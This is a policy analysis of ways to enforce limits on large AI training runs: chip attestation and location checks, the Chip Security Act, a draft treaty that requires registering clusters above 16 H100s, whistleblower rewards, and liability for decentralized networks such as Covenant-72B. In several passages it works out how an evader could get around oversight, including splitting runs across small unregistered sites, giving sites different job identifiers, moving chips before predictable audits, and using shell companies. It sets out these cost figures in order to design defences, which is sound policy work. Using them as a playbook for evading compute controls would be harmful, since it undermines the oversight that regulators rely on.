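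The number of sites doesn't appear in the formula. Shavit confirms that the design covers chips spread over several data centers or cloud providers, as long as they are all data center chips. If several owners might be colluding, inspectors have to treat their chips as one pool. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do them, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The workload grows with the number of chips, and it grows much faster if the threshold falls. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, inspectors would have to check roughly a quarter of an owner's 100,000 chips every year.

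Small sites would make each visit more expensive. Shavit suggests bringing the selected chips to a neutral location instead, which would also suit owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings.

### Showing that chips worked on the same model

Suppose four sites train one model and merge their copies every 83 minutes. A regulator could ask for three kinds of record to link the sites without seeing the model.

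The simplest way to link chips at different sites to one training run is a job identifier, a number that the developer's software gives to every chip in the run and that each chip includes in its signed log. The shared number makes it easy to add up the run's compute. This works for a company that wants to prove its compliance, but a developer that wants to hide a run would give each site a different number.

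Signed snapshots are harder to fake. Immediately after a merge, all four sites hold the same parameters, so a central office could spot matching hashes without receiving the parameters themselves. Shavit's random snapshots would rarely capture this match, because with 500 steps between merges, only about one snapshot in 500 would come before the copies diverge again. The firmware would have to log a hash at every merge instead. Also, the slightest difference between two copies produces unrelated hashes. A fingerprint that tolerated small differences would solve this but would also reveal more about the model.

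The sites could also log the updates they exchange. If each network card signed a hash of every message, the sending site's log entry would match the receiving site's. Encrypting the message or passing it through an intermediary would change the hash, so the chips would have to log the contents before encryption and after decryption.

Private set intersection is a group of cryptographic methods for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest. These methods could limit what the central office learned about lawful projects. The office would also have to ignore the hashes of published models, or it would link strangers who had downloaded the same one.

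Shavit's transcripts could make matching unnecessary. To stop owners from reporting one long run as many short ones, every run would have to start from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce. A site in a split run restarts from a merged model after each synchronization, and its owner could not explain those parameters without disclosing the other sites' updates. The requirement would also expose a half-trained model that had moved from one cloud account to another. It would inconvenience people who fine-tune open models, since they also start from parameters someone else trained, unless a link to the published original counted as an explanation.

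All this depends on transcripts that are hard to fake. Shavit built on a method called proof of learning, which researchers later fooled. He called for a stronger version that would hold up even if an owner spent more on the forgery than on the original training. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for such forgeries as an open problem.

### Six layers instead of one

Baker and colleagues, drawing on 18 expert interviews, propose combining security features on the chip with five other largely independent ways to verify an agreement: network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each of the six should eventually be able to detect violations by itself, so that a failure in one does not ruin the whole system.

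Under the proposal, features on the chip would probably give the clearest view of its work, but they have severe security problems, including reliance on suppliers that one side does not trust. Chips that lack the right features could be fitted with external devices. People could probably evade both approaches until much more research is done, whereas whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology. The proposal is meant for uses of thousands of chips over several months. It includes a check for large decentralized collections of chips, but a chip can contribute to that check only if somebody knows the chip exists.

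### Chips that cannot or will not report

Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to modify or even find them. Chinese companies reportedly bought a million gaming and workstation cards in a year, ten times the 100,000 chips in Nvidia's service. Shavit deliberately excludes gaming cards from the design because monitoring them would mean policing people's personal computers.

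Old chips matter less as faster ones replace them, which helps with overseeing frontier training. It helps less with low-communication runs, which can use older chips at separate sites. Chips from manufacturers outside the agreement are a more lasting problem. China's own production is growing, and a US law on Nvidia's exports does not cover it.

Mixing old and new hardware in a run weakens some kinds of attestation more than others. If half of the computing power comes from chips that don't report, a total based on signed counters will be half the true figure and may fall below a threshold. Snapshots are less affected because even one monitored chip contains parameters that reflect the other sites' updates, so the owner still has to explain the whole run. A sensible evader would therefore keep monitored chips out of the run entirely.

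Some new chips would have to be exempt as well. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell from the chip that a job was not training. Telemetry classifiers have since made progress on this, but only on readings that had not been falsified. Until a trustworthy method exists, the system can show only that no prohibited run took place on the chips that an owner agreed to have monitored.

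Compliance would cost even honest owners money. Snapshots interrupt training and, for a large model, take up terabytes, and reruns use compute. Shavit gives no overall figure but thinks companies would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%. Many of the underlying features pay for themselves, because customers want proof that a cloud provider has not copied their data. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft had agreed by 2023 to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks its firmware. Rivals can examine an open design for backdoors, but they still have to confirm that the factory built the chip as designed.

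### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers want location checks mainly to stop smuggling. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. A draft the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have made the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before export.

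The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out that periodic audits at the customer's site would satisfy this version, so the department could choose them over location signals. Rehman objects that an operator could move chips before a predictable visit, and that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The objection to predictable audits seems right, and surprise visits would be a cheap improvement.

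The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Foster, who is also a physicist, Nvidia's representatives assured him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes Foster's account more believable, at least for coarse checks on new chips.

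Supporters argue that tracking would allow more trade. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, contends that without tracking, the government must choose between broad export restrictions and widespread smuggling. Beijing has denounced the bill and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The bill is close to passing but was not yet law on 5 December 2026. House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December. At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking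 computers with Nvidia chips into China.

As Faisal describes it, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Neither would record what the chips compute, so a developer could split a training run among lawfully exported chips and still comply. If the department chose inventory monitoring, the chips would not have to sign any data.

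## Registering small clusters, with whistleblowers and inspections

Many chips in use today cannot attest to anything, but governments could still require their owners to declare them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this idea furthest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, and their draft treaty would halt development of such AI, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. The draft is still a good test of registration, because a training run that could escape its rules could also escape every weaker rule now in force.

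### A limit of 16 chips

The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from US and Chinese inspectors. So that the ban could be enforced, owners would have to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could enter.

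Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them. It would update the register every 90 days and announce any chip transfer 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger monitored data center and use them remotely.

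At 40% utilization, a cluster of exactly 16 H100s performs about

$$16 \times 0.99 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

in a year, so it would need five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which shortens this to two years. They consider that slow enough to make a single unregistered site impractical for a banned run. Few individuals would exceed the limit by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

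Many small sites working together would be much faster. The draft forbids this too, because it defines a cluster to include chips in different places that share a workload. A violation would be hard to prove, since the owner of a small site could deny any link to the others, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out.

### What it would cost to stay below the limit

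Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what such an evader would have to spend. It starts with the operations that the chips perform and multiplies them by four efficiency factors:

$$C_{\text{useful}} = C_{\text{performed}} \times \eta_{\text{interval}} \times \eta_{\text{compression}} \times \eta_{\text{copies}} \times \eta_{\text{splitting}}$$

The first factor accounts for drift between copies of the model that rarely synchronize, which wastes about 2% to 10% of the compute. Compressing the updates wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies usually causes the largest loss, from 10% to 85%. The last factor applies only if several sites share one copy of the model and compress the data they pass between them.

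Rahman gives the evader two years. An overly long run is pointless if somebody can start later, with better technology and more money, and finish first. The longest worthwhile run is therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates the answer is about four and a half months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%, which gives 740 days. A rule that slows the whole field thus also gives an evader more time.

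| Useful training compute | Threshold it would pass | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft agreement | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The largest run looks much less alarming after the adjustment in the last column. Small sites can hold only fairly small models, and training a small model for longer brings diminishing returns. For $3.8 billion, the evader would get a model about as good as one that a data center could train with a fifth of the compute. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for moderate cases, since developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

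On the other hand, laws count all operations performed, useful or not. In the 10²⁵ case the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the evader would pass the EU's threshold with less hardware than the table suggests. The costs cover only hardware, not staff, premises or electricity.

Of the three estimates, the $1.6 million figure is close to what developers have demonstrated, while the $3.8 billion figure is a rough guess. The largest published run with these methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half of the first threshold in the table, a twentieth of the second and a two-hundredth of the third. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to models with at most 16 billion parameters and extrapolated them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. Covenant-72B did better than some of the simulator's original assumptions,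 for example by compressing its updates 146-fold with negligible loss. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of good training text and machines that always report on time.

### A second limit, on memory

Scher and colleagues originally defined the 16-chip limit by computing speed alone. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site using them could have 4,000 gigabytes of memory without having to register, about three times as much as 16 H100s have. More memory lets each site hold a larger model, which avoids much of the loss in the last column of the table.

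Rahman therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and the draft now includes it. Owners would have to register any cluster that exceeded either limit. The largest model that fits at an unregistered site would fall from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader could train a smaller model or split a larger one across sites, but both options waste compute.

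Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force an evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly 50%, to around $46 million. MIRI's post from a month earlier gives the same increase in sites but says the change "nearly doubles the cost". Rahman's figure seems the better one to use because it applies to a stated amount of compute, while the post refers only to frontier-scale models.

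The limit would not change the other two estimates, because Rahman's cheapest setups for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already have no more than 1,280 gigabytes per site. The amendment makes some runs more expensive and easier to notice. It is worth having because it puts little burden on honest owners, but MIRI's claim that it "closes the distributed training loophole" is too strong.

### Ways to find unregistered sites

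Rahman rates several ways of catching an evader and advises against capping internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic. The table shows the measures Rahman favors.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower program | High | Low | Very low |
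| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Financial investigation | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

These ratings are one researcher's judgment, and nobody has tested the measures against a hidden training network.

**Chip registries.** The register in the draft agreement lists clusters, so a site at or below the limit never appears on it. A chip registry would instead record who owns each chip and when it changes hands or goes out of use. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the past few years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies and comparing them with the clusters that owners have declared. A company that had bought 500 chips and declared none would have to explain where they were. Spreading out a run makes this check more effective, because the evader needs more hardware. Rahman estimates that at 10²⁵ FLOP,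 a distributed run costs about three times as much as a centralized one.

Under the draft, governments need only make a "reasonable effort" to track sales of loose chips. That spares small owners some paperwork, but it leaves a gap in tracking the chips a split training run would use. Governments could also pay owners to hand over their chips or house them in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues would extend these payments to broken chips, in case someone repaired them.

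**Whistleblowers.** A run at many sites needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report it. Suppose that each person who knows enough to report the run has a 0.5% chance of doing so in any year. If n people work on it for T years and decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.005)^{nT}$$

| People who know | Chance of a report within two years |
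|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 250 | 92% |

The 0.5% figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a memory limit and a whistleblower program would work well together. If staff numbers grew with the number of sites, a fivefold increase in sites would move the evader down one row.

In practice, people do not decide independently. An evader would choose loyal staff and tell most technicians that they were maintaining ordinary servers. MIRI argues that a hidden network would need tens of thousands of sites, so someone would be bound to talk. Rahman later estimated only a few thousand sites for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and dozens for 10²⁵. A handful of people could manage a run that barely passed 10²⁴, so a whistleblower program would be least reliable at the threshold that matters most to the treaty.

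Rewards could make reports more likely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. In 2016, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch earned $83 million after a $415 million settlement. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, reports that the commission's reward program helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

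Scher and colleagues' draft protects informants from retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offers asylum to them and their families. It offers no cash, because governments might regard that as paying their citizens to betray them, but asylum is probably worth more than money to an engineer at a secret government site.

**The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act**, a US bill, would reward people who report violations of export controls. The House version would pay informants 10% to 30% of any fine above $1 million and let them sue an employer that retaliated, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Informants would not have to be US citizens. The Senate passed its version unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill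 then went to the House, where a committee had approved the companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

The bill could help officials find smuggled chips, but a developer that split a run among lawfully bought chips would break no export rule, so nobody could claim a reward for reporting it. Rahman suggests a parallel program for unauthorized training. That program could not copy the bill's formula, because the bill rewards only reports that lead to fines above $1 million, and California's SB 53 caps penalties at that amount. A fixed reward from public funds would avoid the problem.

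Protection from retaliation has a similar gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so they don't cover warnings about risks that are still legal. Today, a technician who noticed a suspicious group of small sites often couldn't point to any law it broke.

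**Financial investigation.** Rahman argues that purchases worth millions or billions of dollars are easy to detect when private buyers make them in a market economy. This is convincing for the $3.8 billion run, but the $1.6 million run, or even one costing $31 million, would be hard to pick out among ordinary purchases of AI hardware. Buying for each site separately would make the individual payments even smaller.

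Investigators would do better to look for connections between buyers than for large sums. For example, one person might control several companies that each bought just under the limit. Banks already look for such patterns. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which one bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They also note that buyers could use shell companies to evade detection.

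The draft agreement would require a government to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 of these short-notice inspections a year.

Twenty random visits to a country's offices and warehouses would almost certainly find nothing, so inspectors need a list of suspects. If tips and purchase records produced a list of 1,000 buildings, 30 of which belonged to a hidden network, 20 random inspections from the list would have about a 46% chance of reaching at least one of the 30. If the evader needed 150 sites and all of them were on the list, the chance would be about 96%.

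After finding a site, inspectors would still need records linking it to the others, and 24 hours is plenty of time to delete those records. Rahman also warns that training with newer methods can continue after some sites are lost, and recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, which could use up the whole year's inspection quota.

The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out 18 inspections a year. It is a weaker precedent than it seems for finding an undeclared room with two servers in it, because Wasil and colleagues describe the treaty's inspections as highly structured visits to count specific weapons.

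### Governments that hide their own runs

All these measures are less effective against a state. A government compiles its own country's register, controls its police and can put chips on a military base. It would have less reason than a company to use small sites, except to avoid detection by foreign satellites.

The draft agreement requires the United States and China to agree on every short-notice inspection, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A rule that inspections go ahead unless both countries object would remove this veto, though both might refuse to sign it.

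The two MIRI works differ on whistleblower programs. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for checking on other countries and only somewhat useful at home, while Rahman rates them high against private evaders and low against states. Scher and colleagues seem to be judging how valuable an insider's report would be, and Rahman how likely a program is to get one. A report may be the only way to learn about a secret government site, but a reward program in Washington has little chance of reaching an insider there.

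Even uncertain detection can deter a government. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a cheater who must stay hidden weighs both the likelihood and the consequences of discovery. Under the draft, those consequences could include sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes on data centers. Such threats might discourage cheating, but they also make a false accusation extremely dangerous, and evidence from small sites would often be ambiguous.

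Another problem is that officials have already lost track of some chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even the lower figure is about 30 times the number needed to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days in one data center. Sales records would show only the first buyer of these chips, so officials would have to monitor the black market and repair shops, and perhaps pose as buyers.

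The draft treaty expects governments to find the largest clusters on the first day but allows two years to find those with 16 to 100 chips. Rahman's evader also has about two years to train a model, so a run that began when the treaty took effect could finish before the register was complete.

### Whether 16 chips is too low

A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would leave more computing power unregistered. The table uses 40% utilization and the draft's timetable.

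| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in a year | Time for one cluster to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | When governments should have found them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 29 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10 months | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 50 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Satellites and electricity data help with the first row of the table and hardly at all with the last two. A limit of 100 chips would therefore be much more practical for a country that wanted to enforce only a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also exempt many university laboratories. But it would make evasion easier, because larger sites can hold larger models and the evader has fewer copies to merge.

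Critics can also object that the register could be used for surveillance. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, and they propose a narrow legal mandate and multilateral control as safeguards. They argue that a private company with sole control of superintelligence would be more dangerous. That argument will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence soon, and it does not justify a 16-chip register for enforcing ordinary transparency laws.

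Any fixed limit would soon be out of date. Computing power per dollar has been improving by about 37% a year. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost roughly $100,000 after five years, which many more small businesses could afford. Better training methods also cut the compute needed by about two-thirds a year. To keep up with them, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years, which is close to the power of a few gaming cards.

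Scher and colleagues would avoid this by restricting research, including work on more efficient chips, better training algorithms and distributed training methods that could bypass monitored facilities. Those restrictions would probably cover further development of DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind now publishes.

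## Liability and licensing for network operators

Volunteer networks are much easier to find than hidden sites, because they advertise for members. Deciding whom to hold responsible is harder, because each party can argue that another trained the model. In a permissionless network, which anyone may join without approval, one company may write the training software, another may run the payment system, strangers may supply the chips, and a website may host the finished model.

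### Who controlled the Covenant-72B run

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, is a good test case because anyone with suitable hardware could help train it. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's model Consilience accepted only approved contributors.

In each round, contributors trained their own copies of the model for 20 minutes and uploaded compressed updates to online storage. A program called a validator tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model, ranked the contributors and chose up to 20 updates to merge. Contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) with its own crypto token.

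| Role | Who filled it | Power over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol author | Covenant AI for the training software, the Opentensor Foundation for Bittensor | Change the rules |
| Coordinator | Covenant AI | Choose the model, training text and settings |
| Validator | Whoever ran the scoring program | Accept or reject each update |
| Compute contributor | At least 70 participants | Join, leave or submit bad updates |
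| Token holder | Anyone who bought Bittensor's tokens | Shift rewards between projects by trading |
| Publisher | Covenant AI | Decide whether to release the model, and under what license |
| Host | Cloudflare for the updates, Hugging Face for the model | Remove the files |

In most respects, Covenant AI was an ordinary developer using other people's chips. It exercised control throughout, changing the training settings when progress stalled, fine-tuning the finished model outside the network and releasing the result under an open-source license.

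Control over the blockchain is even more concentrated. Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation authorize every change to its core software, according to Bittensor's *Governance*, and token holders have no vote on the blockchain itself. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a future system in which up to 32 large investors and project owners could cancel a change, though two of the three key holders would still have to approve it first. The system was not yet operating in mid-2026.

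Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing its results. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre" and accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off the company's rewards. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied having that power and said that selling some tokens had affected rewards just as anyone's trades would. He did not respond to the claim about effective control of the three keys. TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor's Governance Evolution Matters* reports that Steeves announced criteria in May for blocking rewards to some projects, such as abandoned ones. A network that can adopt such a policy has somebody in charge, though this doesn't prove Dare's account of April.

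Psyche, Nous Research's network, gives more of the coordinator's work to software. The company's *Democratizing AI* describes a program on the Solana blockchain that keeps the list of participants, assigns training data at random and picks some contributors to check on others. *The Next Phase of Psyche*, also from Nous, claims that runs have "no human intermediary", but in the same post the company announces which models the network will train next. Pluralis Research also restricts who can join its Agora run. A computer has to wait for authorization, according to *Running Agora*.

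Each of these networks has a company that a regulator could contact, but the law still has to make that company responsible, rather than someone who owns some of the chips.

### Existing law, role by role

The EU AI Act places its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading the model to a repository does not make the repository's owner the provider, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. The Commission normally treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, so the natural candidate for Covenant-72B is Covenant AI rather than the people who lent chips, who neither chose nor released the model.

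The Act's open-source exemption depends on how the provider releases the model, not on who trained it. According to the European Commission, it removes only some of the provider's duties. To qualify, the provider must let people use, modify and redistribute the model under its license, publish the parameters and information about the model's design and use, and not charge for access. Paying contributors in tokens is not charging users, so it should not by itself end the exemption, but a network that reserved its model for token holders would probably lose it.

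If a network had no coordinator, the provider under the Act might be its members, counted together as a "body", or the first person to release the model under their own name. The Commission's guidelines leave this open.

Under California's SB 53, the developer is the person who starts the training and uses the computing power. A coordinator clearly starts the training. It is less clear that it "uses" chips that belong to volunteers, but a court could reasonably find that it does, because it decides what those chips compute. A contributor who supplies a twentieth of the total computing power would not reach the law's threshold alone.

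The revenue test for the law's heavier duties also works poorly for networks. It counts affiliates' revenue, as PolicyRisk notes, but a foundation whose tokens are worth billions could have almost no revenue. The state's technology department can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Adding a sentence about coordinated third-party hardware would be an easy fix.

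Neither law is designed to compensate people injured by a model. They would usually have to prove negligence: that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their loss. The most plausible defendant is a coordinator that released a model without testing it for obvious dangers. It could reply that the criminal who misused its model would have done just as much harm with another open model. The claim against a contributor is much weaker, because the network averages each update with many others and nobody can trace an injury to a single update.

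Deliberate sabotage could be an exception, but might be hard to prove. Nous Research acknowledges that it has only a theoretical model for verifying contributors' work, and that honest contributors' machines produce slightly different results. Slight, repeated manipulation may fall within that normal range. A rule that held validators responsible for every bad update would therefore require a test that doesn't yet exist.

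Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. In the United States, it generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute defective products, and courts disagree about when software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That would protect a hobby project, but a company that builds the project's model into a paid product could still be liable for a defect. A network that earns money through a token falls between these two cases.

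### Precedents from decentralized finance

Courts have already had to decide who is liable for financial services that run on a blockchain. Two of the main disputes concern Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Others concern decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members make decisions by voting with tokens.

| Case | Decision | Position in December 2026 |
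|---|---|---|
| *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* | A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, because nobody owned them | The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025 |
| *United States v. Storm* | A jury convicted a Tornado Cash co-founder of a money-transmitting offense in August 2025, but could not agree on money laundering and sanctions charges | Motion for acquittal pending, retrial on the other two charges due in April 2027 |
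| *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* | A federal court ruled in 2023 that a DAO was a "person" under commodities law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close | Judgment by default, since the DAO never appeared in court |
| *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* and *Samuels v. Lido DAO* | Judges let claims proceed that some token holders were general partners in a business | Early rulings on whether the claims were plausible, not findings of fact |

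The sanctions ruling offers little protection to training networks. The court stressed that Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the ability to alter the programs in question. Bittensor's three key holders can alter theirs, and a training run needs someone to choose the model and the data. The ruling also depended on the meaning of "property" in a sanctions statute and did not give developers of autonomous software general immunity.

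Roman Storm's case comes closer to the question of when authors are responsible. Prosecutors accused Storm of helping criminals launder more than $1 billion, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The two sides dispute whether *Cox v. Sony* helps the defense. In that recent decision, the Supreme Court declined to hold an internet provider liable for its customers' music piracy. Prosecutors replied that Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to the provider's, Inner City Press (2026) reports. If Storm's conviction survives, it will suggest that developers can be criminally liable for a blockchain service they help to operate. But his offense concerned the business of transmitting money, and no equivalent law covers training a model.

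A ruling on another mixer, Bitcoin Fog, is less useful. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the service. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the decision concerned the place of trial and the evidence linking him to the service, not the responsibility of someone who only writes code.

The Ooki judgment applies better to AI training. The founders of the original company had transferred control to the DAO and told its community that this would make the project hard for regulators to reach. The court still let the regulator deliver its lawsuit through the DAO's online help box and discussion forum. A company that handed control of its training run to token holders could not count on escaping enforcement either. However, the court could rely on a statute that already treated associations as persons, so an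 AI law would need a similar definition. Nobody defended the DAO, so the judgment also shows less about how a contested case would end.

The partnership cases pose the greatest danger to individuals. Under US law, people can form a general partnership without signing anything, by running a business together for profit as co-owners. Each partner is then personally liable for all the partnership's debts. In the Lido case, the judge let the claims proceed against three large investment firms that had allegedly taken part in running the DAO, but dismissed those against a fourth whose role was less clear.

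Most holders of Bittensor's tokens have a better defense than the investors in those cases, because they have no vote. Compute contributors also have a better defense, because partnership law does not presume that people who receive a share of the profits as payment for services are partners. A contributor who earns tokens for chip time looks more like a contractor. People who hold many tokens, validate updates and help steer the project have a weaker defense.

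### Does decentralization disperse power?

Network operators argue that heavy regulation would protect the companies they want to challenge. Long (2024), the founder of Pluralis Research, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that if only a few huge companies can train leading models, they will collect most of the profit and decide who gets access. Nous Research adds that those companies also decide which values the models follow. Kryś and colleagues think cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power.

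Long cites Bitcoin to answer the objection that volunteers could never gather enough hardware. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times the power needed for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. A reward can attract that much hardware, but Bitcoin's specialized machines cannot train AI models, and technology companies have since built much larger data centers.

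Existing networks distribute hardware more than they distribute control. Contributors to the Covenant-72B model had no formal vote on the training text or the release. Each also needed a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. The public can download the model, but this is also true of open models that companies trained in one data center.

The strongest argument for lighter rules on independent networks is that they are insurance against companies no longer publishing their models. Kryś and colleagues note that this could happen, and that independent networks would then be one of the few remaining sources. That is a good reason to keep compliance costs low for new networks, but a weaker reason to exempt a network that trains one of the most powerful models, because a dangerous model can do the same harm however many people trained it. Long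 leaves the effects on AI safety to later posts, but describes the goal as an "uncensored" competitor to the large companies. That goal may be hard to reconcile with a duty to restrict dangerous uses.

### A license for large coordinators

Governments could require a license for anyone who coordinates a training run above a certain size on other people's hardware. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, even Covenant-72B would not have needed one. An applicant would name a responsible person, describe the planned model, keep records of accepted updates and show that it could pause the run. Licensing would give a regulator a chance to act before the parameters spread. The requirements would add little work for an organized company, since coordinators already choose the model and monitor its progress.

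A coordinator could avoid the license by moving to a country that doesn't require one. Contributors in other countries might hardly notice. The country it left could forbid residents from joining unlicensed networks, but it would then be enforcing the rule against people with a few servers instead of the coordinator.

Free speech law limits how licensing rules can be designed in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a rule requiring permission to publish training software would invite a serious legal challenge. Requiring a license to operate a large training run is easier to defend, because it regulates an activity and leaves people free to publish and discuss the code. Courts have not settled how much protection a model's parameters receive, so a license condition that let officials block publication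 of the parameters would be legally riskier than one that let officials pause training.

### A legal representative

A milder rule would require each network to appoint a person or company that can receive official requests and answer lawsuits. The EU AI Act already requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It exempts open-source providers unless their models pose systemic risk, so the provider of a model the size of Covenant-72B would not need one. Ending that exemption for networks that pay contributors would cover most of the known companies without affecting hobbyists who share a model for free.

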